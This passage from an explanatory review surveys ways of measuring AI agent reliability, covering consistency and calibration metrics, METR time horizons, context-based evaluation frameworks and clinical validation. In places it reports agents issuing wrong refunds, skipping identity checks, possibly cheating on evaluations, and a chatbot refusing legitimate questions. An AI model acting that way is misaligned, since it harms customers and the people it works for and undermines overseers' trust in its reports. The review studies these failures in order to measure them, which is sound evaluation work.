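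R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1).

If an agent completes 80% of tasks as first worded and 68% after rewording, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", it scores 0.85, the second rate divided by the first. This ratio compares only averages, so an agent that failed ten tasks it had previously solved and solved ten others it had previously failed would still score 1, although its users would have good reason to find it erratic.

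For calibration, the agent states how confident it is in each result, and testers sort the results into B groups by confidence. With n_b of the N results in group b, average confidence c̄_b and actual success rate ȳ_b, the score is

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. On another 40 tasks it is 60% confident and gets 24 right, which matches its stated confidence. The 15-point gap applies to 60% of the tasks, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.91. Calibration alone can mislead, because an agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure discrimination as well, and use the Brier score, which is sensitive to both, as their overall predictability score.

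The safety score is 1 minus the same product that Pan and colleagues use for risk, the chance of a violation times its average severity:

R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

S_comp is the share of tasks without a violation. S_harm is 1 minus the average severity of violating tasks, with low severity counted as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because high scores on those dimensions could hide a rare catastrophe. Their safety score has a milder version of the same problem. Four low-severity violations in 100 tasks and one high-severity violation in 100 tasks both give 0.99, so a deployer needs to look at the two components separately.

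### The test of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, agents talk to simulated users and change bookings or issue refunds in a database. An earlier audit had found errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 verified ones.

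Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel calculations and the load on the provider's servers. The team then had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

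Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured and so leave fewer ways to fail, but they do not rule out differences in difficulty or test procedure as the explanation.

Some dimensions improved much more than others:

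- Calibration is noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models.
- Violations of rules fell markedly, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.
- Most models coped well with broken tools and altered formats, though the team tried only a limited range of changes.
- Sensitivity to paraphrases still varied widely between models, with modest improvements in the latest ones.
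- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.
- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied greatly.

Surprisingly, agents handled a failed database call better than a reworded request. This may be because a failed call returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas nothing alerts it when it misreads a sentence.

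Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more solutions to choose from. The formula may also account for part of it. A weak model that fails a hard task five times out of five scores 1, while a better model that solves it three times out of five scores 0.04. A model that improves from never solving a task to sometimes solving it therefore loses consistency, which makes the slow growth of the overall score somewhat less alarming than it looks. A deployer could keep consistent failures from raising the score by reporting consistency only on tasks that the agent can solve at least once.

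The evidence is narrow in other ways. Each benchmark used a single agent set-up (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), and another set-up might produce a different profile. With 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Five runs of those tasks make only 130 attempts, so a violation that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would probably not appear. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Running the agents at zero temperature may also make them look better than they would in use, since developers sometimes need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy.

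The team found that nearly all agents scored better on accuracy, predictability and safety when tested on the verified τ-bench tasks instead of the full set, which included faulty ones. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. An agent that gives the right answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Anyone who had used the original 50 tasks would have blamed the agents for some of the benchmark's errors. Other researchers were able to find these errors, which is an argument for public tests, since nobody outside a company can audit its private ones.

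### Whether capability makes the measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately, though critics might say that better models will be reliable anyway. They accept this objection only for a model that is always right, which could also truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. For any other model, they call it "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

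How soon the objection starts to matter depends on the metric. An agent's score for outcome consistency from run to run can be no lower than (2a − 1)², where a is its average success rate, because the average of a set of squared numbers is never below the square of the numbers' average. At 60% accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so accuracy barely constrains it. At 95% it must be at least 0.81, and at 99% at least 0.96. The objection is therefore largely right about outcome consistency once accuracy passes about 95%.

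Benchmark accuracy is weaker evidence of robustness, because it is measured only on the benchmark's own wording and data formats. Scoring 99% there doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy when those change. It also fails as evidence of safety, since an agent can complete every task and still skip an identity check. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a booking without verifying the caller's identity after the caller volunteers a booking reference. The result is correct because the caller was the right person, but a thief with the reference could get the booking changed the same way.

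How far models are from perfect accuracy depends on the work. The study's newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and stronger ones have appeared since. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. When results are this uneven, a deployer gains a lot from knowing where an agent fails and whether it fails there every time.

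### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task duration at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. The duration is the time a human expert needs, and agents are usually several times faster. A two-hour horizon at 50% therefore means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that it can work unattended for two hours.

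METR gives each agent six attempts at each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and α and β are constants fitted to each agent. Each doubling of t lowers the left-hand side by β. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the fitted p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which it is 0.8.

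The two horizons can be far apart. In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. It had a large lead over earlier models at 50%, the headline figure, but none at 80%. A deployer who needed four successes out of five would have gained little by switching to it.

A model's chance of success can be far from 50% on individual tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks would be at least 0.67 by Rabanser and colleagues' formula. Much of the unreliability in METR's measurements seems to come from differences between tasks, and a user could in principle learn to predict it.

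### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. An agent might have a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the constant failure rate of reliability engineering, with human working time in place of hours of operation. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

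R(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a two-hour half-life completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, another version of Ord's argument, suggests this is because a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt.

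Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival that allows the failure rate to change:

R(t) = exp(−(λt)^k).

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. The rate rises if k is above 1, as with a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model. Most values were between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower failure rates throughout, but their k was no closer to the human figure. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord found the evidence for a falling failure rate convincing because it held for every model. He puts the typical k at about 0.6.

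The change matters most away from the 50% point. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the two curves give these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 24 hours | 0.02% | 5% |

On the falling-rate curve, the agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones. Its 99% horizon shrinks from about 100 seconds to six. This should discourage a business that wants an agent to do simple jobs almost without error.

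Hamilton takes the falling rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go. Another explanation is that the tasks differ. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task but is higher for some kinds of work than others. Its successes on long tasks will come almost entirely from the kinds with low failure rates, so the average curve will flatten and k will come out below 1, even though the agent never recovers from anything. GPT-5's split between tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved fits this explanation well. METR's published curves cannot distinguish between the two explanations because they relate success to task length and do not track when each failure happened. Researchers would need to examine where in each attempt the agent went wrong.

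The data also do not settle which curve to use. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 language models, and each fitted better on seven. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, but according to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's logistic curve implies. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could dominate the result. It expects the trend at higher thresholds to resemble the trend at 50% and 80%, but even a matching trend would not give the horizon's length at those thresholds, which a deployer needs to know.

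### How firm the horizons are

By 2026 METR's suite was running short of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Of its 228 tasks, METR (2026) counted 31 that take a person eight hours or longer in a January note on the suite's expansion, up from 14 in the original suite. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

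Choices in the analysis matter more as the suite runs out of hard tasks. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times, which METR had treated as exact. Allowing for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are thus much better evidence of how fast agents improve than of what a particular agent can do.

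Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for an AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AI models solved it, then compared this with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A small improvement can therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a large improvement. They do not dispute the overall exponential growth. Because Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, within the range where difficulty hardly rose, comparisons at 80% probably need the most care. Nguyen and Fithian also note that 29% of the human times are values from experts, used where METR had no valid measurements.

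METR uses tasks that software can score automatically, which excludes much ordinary work. It found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected horizons with figures on work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the projected 80% horizon he uses is 26.7 hours, while an OpenAI figure works out at about 12 minutes. This comparison overstates the case against METR, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a different capability index, not measured by METR. But the gap is so wide that differences in method are unlikely to explain all of it.

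METR has begun to test models on less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its latest update, appeared on 20 November. It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such tests are closer to real work, but they depend on the judgement of particular people, so they would be harder for another laboratory to repeat.

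### Repeating the tests

A single round of tests measures an agent in one fixed environment. Rabanser and colleagues call for testers to rerun their agents at regular intervals, because an agent's surroundings keep changing. They also want benchmarks that generate new versions of each task, with renamed fields, reordered data or deliberate faults, which would make it harder for an agent to find the answers online. But if the tasks change, a lower score in June than in January might mean that the agent got worse or that the tasks got harder. Testers could also keep a private set of unchanged tasks to tell the difference.

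Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial to live work, with stricter requirements if nobody reviews the agent's output. They regard good scores as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

Frequent testing is also slow and expensive. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Its staff have to repair broken tasks, rerun attempts that stopped for technical reasons and check whether the agent cheated. In the months after its May update, METR had still not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. An airline that edits its refund agent's prompt every month cannot wait for an outside laboratory to test each version.

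## The in-context view: reliability judged with the people who use the system

The customers in τ-bench are simulated, and no airline employee reads the agent's decisions, overrules them, or gives up on the agent and handles the request by phone. People who hold the in-context view count such reactions as part of the system's behavior. They see reliability as a property of a system in use, and think evaluators have to measure the differences between users and settings instead of removing them.

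Two related works set out this view in detail. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a six-stage procedure for evaluating an AI system in the setting where it will be used. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a group at Virginia State University that intends to run such evaluations for many organisations at once. Both are proposals with illustrative examples but no trial results.

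### Users as part of the system

Schwartz and Waters object to figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" because nobody can tell what the 11% refers to, for whom or under which conditions. Suppose a model puts a false statement in 11% of the summaries it writes for each of two hospital departments. Staff in one department catch 90% of these errors, so 1.1% of its summaries go into use with an error. Staff in the other are newer and busier and catch 20%, so 8.8% of its summaries do. Even the first department may save no time if checking the summaries takes longer than writing them would have.

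Waters calls this variability "user entropy". It covers how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit them into their work, and it combines with the model's own randomness. Schwartz and Waters give no formula, but a standard result in statistics separates the two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | u)] + Var(E[Y | u]).

Y is 1 when an attempt succeeds and 0 when it fails, and u is the user. The first term is the average variance between repeated attempts by the same user, and the second is the variance between users' success rates. If half the users succeed 95% of the time and half succeed 55% of the time, the average is 75%, the first term is 0.1475 and the second is 0.04. A tester who ran one person's request many times would measure run-to-run consistency for that person but miss the 40-point gap between the groups.

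Some failures also don't happen at a particular moment. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a model's immediate outputs from secondary effects, such as changed workflows, and from tertiary effects, such as long-term changes in productivity. A student who gradually stops working things out alone may lose a skill even though every answer from the chatbot was acceptable. An engineer couldn't calculate R(t) for this loss because there would be no failure event to count until someone set a threshold, such as a certain fall in marks on work done without the chatbot.

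Pan and colleagues also count people as part of the system, as their example of the technician and the outdated procedure shows, so the two views agree on the system's boundary. They differ more on where the definition of failure comes from. Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to start with the priorities of people in the setting, and only then look for data and metrics.

### From a worry to a monitoring plan

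CIRCLE stands for Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. Each stage produces a document that evaluators use in the next one. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a classroom chatbot that teachers and students might rely on too much.

| Stage | Output | What happens in the classroom example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Context brief | School leaders, teachers and the community describe their concerns, and evaluators name one of them "over-reliance": people may defer their own judgement to the chatbot |
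| Identify | Evaluation design plan | Evaluators narrow this to changes in how people review content and hand over decisions, then choose methods and scenarios |
| Represent | Evaluation execution plan | Teachers from different schools, with different seniority and experience of AI, use the chatbot in trials |
| Compare | Findings synthesis report | Evaluators work out how often teachers check the chatbot's quizzes against the required learning outcomes |
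| Learn | Stakeholder insights brief | Teachers and school leaders discuss the findings and decide what to change |
| Extend | Continuous monitoring plan | Schools watch for over-reliance and for shifts in learning outcomes as classroom use changes |

Over-reliance is a construct, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and evaluators measure it through several indicators. They identify it through interviews, workshops or written exercises, because teachers know things about their work that aren't written in any school policy. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) applies this first stage to an AI system that screens applicants for jobs as rail operations controllers. The evaluators draw on internal documents and interviews with human resources staff. They also note that problems might arise if recruiters short of time rely on the system's rankings,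 or if the selection criteria don't match the skills a controller needs during a disruption.

For the trials, Schwartz and colleagues recommend recruiting extra people who do not use AI and giving their responses more weight in the analysis, because the chatbot can affect these people too. Participants receive training and a code of conduct that explains the system's known weaknesses and how to report harm. Automated tests can run alongside the trials on the same software, so evaluators can compare the results directly.

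How often teachers review the quizzes is a limited indicator of reliability, because the share of faulty quizzes that reach students also depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes. Suppose the chatbot omits a required topic from 5% of its mathematics quizzes and 20% of its history quizzes. Mathematics teachers review 40% of theirs, history teachers review 80%, and a review always finds the omission. Then 3% of mathematics quizzes (5% × 60%) and 4% of history quizzes (20% × 20%) reach students with the omission. The history teachers are more careful, but a larger share of their students' quizzes are faulty. Schwartz and colleagues would combine the review rate with chatbot transcripts, students' quiz results and records of what teachers did next, which should help. Evaluators could also plant known faults in some quizzes during a trial and count how many the teachers miss.

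Schwartz and colleagues have evaluators define metrics in the design stage but finalise them during analysis, after the trials. Some adjustment is unavoidable when recruitment falls short or people use the system in unexpected ways, and Schwartz and colleagues ask evaluators to document every deviation. But a school district that has already paid for a chatbot has a motive to choose whichever indicator makes it look best. The district would do better to settle on the main indicator, and the result that would count as failure, before the first trial.

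Monitoring continues at the district, school, classroom and individual levels. Software collects usage patterns and learning outcomes, and people interpret them. Schwartz and colleagues want strict limits on the data so that monitoring does not turn into surveillance of students or teachers. The findings go back to the first stage, where stakeholders may revise the construct. Revising it keeps the measure relevant but can make later results hard to compare with earlier ones, as California's new reporting rules did for disengagements.

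### FRAME's layers of evidence and testing sandbox

A school that completes all six stages learns about one school. Schwartz and Waters want findings that accumulate across many settings, and they divide evidence into three layers:

- Abstract knowledge is about what a model can do in principle. Benchmarks supply it, much as a laboratory test does in medicine.
- Contextual knowledge is about what happened in one setting. It comes from pilots, audits and incident reports, which resemble medical case reports.
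- Systematic knowledge is about how people use a system across many settings over time, and with what consequences. Long field studies and monitoring at several sites supply it, as disease surveillance does in public health.

They illustrate the layers with a field study of generative AI in a workplace. The researchers observed employees handling several AI-assisted tasks at once, taking on a wider range of duties and working more intensely. Managers with only benchmark scores might have assumed that the tools would save time. One such study can correct that assumption for that workplace, but managers elsewhere would need many more studies to know how common the problem is.

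FRAME's planned source of systematic knowledge is a testing sandbox, a controlled environment with two streams of tests. In the first, thousands of remote participants carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what happened. Software logs whether they used the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations and whether they went back to their old way of working. In the second, scripted chatbot sessions run through the same scenarios without participants. People and a language model each label both streams using the same scoring guides, which gives four sets of scores. Evaluators can compare the participants' sessions with the scripted ones to see how real users affect the results, and compare the human labels with the automatic ones to see what the language model misses.

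In a hypothetical example, Schwartz and Waters suggest that transport companies could use the sandbox to decide which steps in routing, exception handling and customer notification still need a dispatcher. If the scripted sessions went smoothly but participants kept overriding the suggested routes, the companies would know which step to examine before automating it.

A "metrics hub" would turn the logs into six families of indicators:

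- how much people use a system
- how it changes their tasks
- how well it works for different groups
- early signs of harm
- value to the organisation
- longer-term effects on culture and society

Schwartz and Waters deliberately leave the formulas open until FRAME's members have validated the metrics. *FRAME*, Virginia State University's web page about the project, describes the sandbox and the hub but lists no completed trials.

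The sandbox also loses some of the realism that motivates the in-context view. FRAME will not use organisations' internal data, so its members recreate each workflow with substitute tasks and, if needed, specialised panels such as qualified nurses. Nurses on a panel have no patients waiting, so they don't face the time pressure that is one of the most likely reasons for accepting an AI system's answer unchecked. Schwartz and Waters acknowledge that substitutes mislead when nobody validates them against the real workflows. Until someone does this for the sandbox, its results will be closer to those of a good standard test than the phrase "real-world evaluation" implies.

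### Building an evaluation around an organisation's objectives

NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework, still a draft when it appeared in August 2026, is a more general method for the same job. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all tests. Under NIST's method, AI systems go through "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. An airline with a refund agent might go through them as follows:

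1. Articulate and organize. The airline states its objectives: correct refunds, and less work for its staff.
2. Define and construct. It decides to measure wrong decisions and the minutes staff spend correcting them, and it designs tests that produce both figures.
3. Apply and measure. It replays old requests, then has staff use the agent on live ones for a month.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. It judges the results against the objectives and looks for what the tests left out, such as passengers who gave up before finishing a request.

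Marks, a risk consultant, reports that the draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. NIST therefore recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real use. Marks worries that organisations will turn the framework into another checklist and report that a system has "passed TEVV".

This flexibility also lets an organisation choose easy objectives. If the airline leaves passengers' interests out of the first stage, later measurements may never reveal that the agent treats passengers badly. CIRCLE gives some protection by starting with stakeholders, but this depends largely on which stakeholders take part and how much power they have. NIST constructed an example assessment to illustrate the draft. This shows that somebody can follow the method, but not that the method finds failures other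 tests miss.

### Results from completed pilots

The closest thing to a trial of the in-context view is a NIST pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Schwartz and Waters helped write the plans for it in 2024. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) calls for fixed prompts to confirm a system's claimed capabilities, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) to put it under stress, and field testing to investigate how people engage with it in regular use.

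Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the two into scores for "validity/reliability" from 0 to 10, on which higher means more risk. It published three examples:

| Source of the score | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
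| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The travel planner and the TV guide scored worse in field testing than on fixed prompts, but the meal planner scored much better. This supports the claim that tests with and without real users give different information, but not that field tests are stricter or closer to the truth. The fixed tests also had only three to eight prompts per task, and the meal planner's included awkward requests, such as one for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". A proper benchmark might have produced scores closer to those from field testing.

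The TV guide provides the strongest argument for asking users. Field testers gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, the failure the task was designed around, but 5 out of 10 each for unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying answers. An evaluator who looked only at the spoiler scores in the questionnaires would have found nothing wrong. But people who have not seen a series can't easily recognise a spoiler, and the annotators, who read the conversations afterwards, did record some risk of guardrail violations.

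The overall scores depend heavily on how NIST combined the test scores. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three test scores. Averaging them would have reduced the meal planner's overall score from 6.30 to about 4.2. NIST was still working on how to express measurement uncertainty. In 111 of 964 uncalibrated risk annotations, annotators could not determine whether an application had broken its rules. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations.

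Singapore ran a larger exercise on systems already in or near use. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications, each tested by a specialist firm for risks the deployer had chosen. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Testers turned the deployers' concerns into specific measures. Changi Airport wanted to know whether its chatbot refused legitimate questions, so testers calculated the percentage of refused requests that it should have answered. Standard Chartered, a bank, wanted consistent draft emails to clients, so testers measured how similar the drafts were when the inputs were the same. Changi General Hospital was concerned about wrong facts and wrong follow-up recommendations in summaries of medical reports.

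In the pilot described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for harmful content. The organisers concluded that running tests was easy and that knowing which ones to run and how to interpret them "was the hard part". The pilot provides good evidence that context shapes what deployers need to test, but little evidence about whether the tests worked, because the organisers chose not to collect the results. It also concentrated on technical testing of the applications and did not study how staff changed their behaviour over months of use.

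### Cost and small samples

Schwartz and colleagues concede that their approach is slower and more expensive than automated testing. It requires interviewers, ethics procedures and many participants, which a single school or small company may be unable to afford. They propose shared infrastructure, in which FRAME would recruit and maintain the panels and organisations would pay to sponsor trials or license the findings. Sponsors could choose the questions but would have no say over methods or publication.

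Recruiting more people at the same few sites helps less than it seems to. Teachers in one school share a head, a curriculum and each other's habits, so their responses resemble one another. The usual correction for this is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of participants, m is the number at each site and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between sites. With 200 teachers in ten schools and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample is only about 69. The same number of teachers in 40 schools would be worth about 143. Evaluators who care about differences between settings need many settings, and each extra one adds to the cost of interviews and recruitment.

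Participants' reports can also mislead. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), researchers had 162 people read a landing page about a chatbot and then complete three tasks with it. In one condition, the page oversold the chatbot. The participants' ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance, so an evaluation that relied on satisfaction alone would partly measure the effect of the developer's marketing. Schwartz and colleagues make a similar complaint about surveys in which executives estimate the return on AI. FRAME's logs and the objective outcomes in the classroom example would both help check what participants report.

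### Comparing sites and predicting failures

If each site defines its own failures, it is hard to tell which site's system is more reliable. Schwartz and colleagues answer that different sites can use the same constructs and metrics while choosing local scenarios. They propose public libraries of constructs, with the indicators for each construct already worked out. Schwartz and Waters add shared scoring guides and "community models", which are summaries of how people in a given setting used a system. A school could compare its results with those from similar schools without exposing its own data.

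Measures with the same name may not share a scale, however. Over-reliance means using quizzes unchecked in the classroom and deferring to rankings in rail recruitment, and there is no obvious way to compare a score of 30% on one with 30% on the other. Even with a single scoring system, NIST warned that comparisons between its three ARIA examples were "not meaningful", because each involved a different application and task. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, future versions will let agencies adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk, so two agencies could score identical behaviour differently. Comparison should be easier between schools that use the same chatbot for the same task. If every site also ran a few identical scenarios and reported them separately from its local ones, evaluators would have a common reference for comparing sites.

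It is still unknown whether the results predict later failures. Schwartz and colleagues expect better predictions because their measures match the outcomes that stakeholders care about. This is plausible, but neither pilot provides evidence for it, since NIST's report contains no follow-up of the applications in later use and Singapore's organisers did not collect test results. Researchers could test it by evaluating one chatbot at, say, 40 schools with both a standard benchmark and the CIRCLE procedure, then recording failures for a year. The benchmark would give every school the same forecast. CIRCLE's extra expense would be easier to justify if its results predicted at which schools more faulty quizzes would reach students.

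## Does evidence from one place hold in another?

A school that reads good reports of a chatbot from other schools still has to decide whether those reports apply to its own teachers and students. Hospitals face the same decision on a larger scale, because hundreds of them may use one vendor's product. Some researchers rely on external validation, which tests a finished model on data from places not involved in building it. Others want local validation, in which each site tests the system on its own cases and in its own workflow.

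Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, a 2023 article in *Nature Medicine*, argue for the local approach, in which each site tests a model before using it and repeats the test at intervals. They observe that external validation has become the last test before deployment, because researchers rarely carry out the real-world studies that should follow it. Researchers also tend to choose outside datasets because they are available, whether or not they resemble the hospitals that will buy the product. Many models use information about how a hospital delivers care as well as about the patient's body. Youssef and colleagues would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much the patients, treatment protocols and data collection differ.

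Other researchers would keep external validation. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls it essential for any tool intended for use outside the setting where it was developed. Models often perform worse elsewhere. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which most deep-learning models did worse on outside data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, found external or multicentre validation in only 5.5% of the records it covered.

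The two sides agree on more than the title of the *Nature Medicine* article suggests. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) start from much the same premises as Youssef and colleagues: patients and measurement procedures vary, and both change over time. But Van Calster and colleagues conclude that researchers should do more validation studies and use them to measure how much results differ between places. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) suggests matching the tests to the intended use, so that testing across institutions matters most for a model that will be used at more than one.

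Youssef and colleagues' proposal also leaves a practical gap, because a hospital choosing between two products usually can't run both on its own patients before signing a contract. At that point, results from other hospitals are the best evidence it has.

### How often an alarm is right

The same test can be useful in one clinic and a nuisance in another, even if it works identically in both. Suppose it flags 90% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who are not (its specificity). Two clinics each test 1,000 patients.

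| | Clinic where 10% are ill | Clinic where 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8% |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 1 |

The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value, or PPV. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and a proportion p of patients who are ill,

PPV = Se·p / (Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)).

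For half its alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the second clinic would need a test with a specificity of about 99.1%.

A clinic that knows how common the illness is among its patients can do this calculation without running a test of its own. But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, and they often don't, partly because a ward of very sick people contains many patients who look as if they have the illness but do not.

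### Equipment, records and workflow

A change of file format was enough to make one model fail. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a program they had built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. They measured it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.90 on images held back from the original collection, but only 0.50 on 523 kidney images from new patients, where it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

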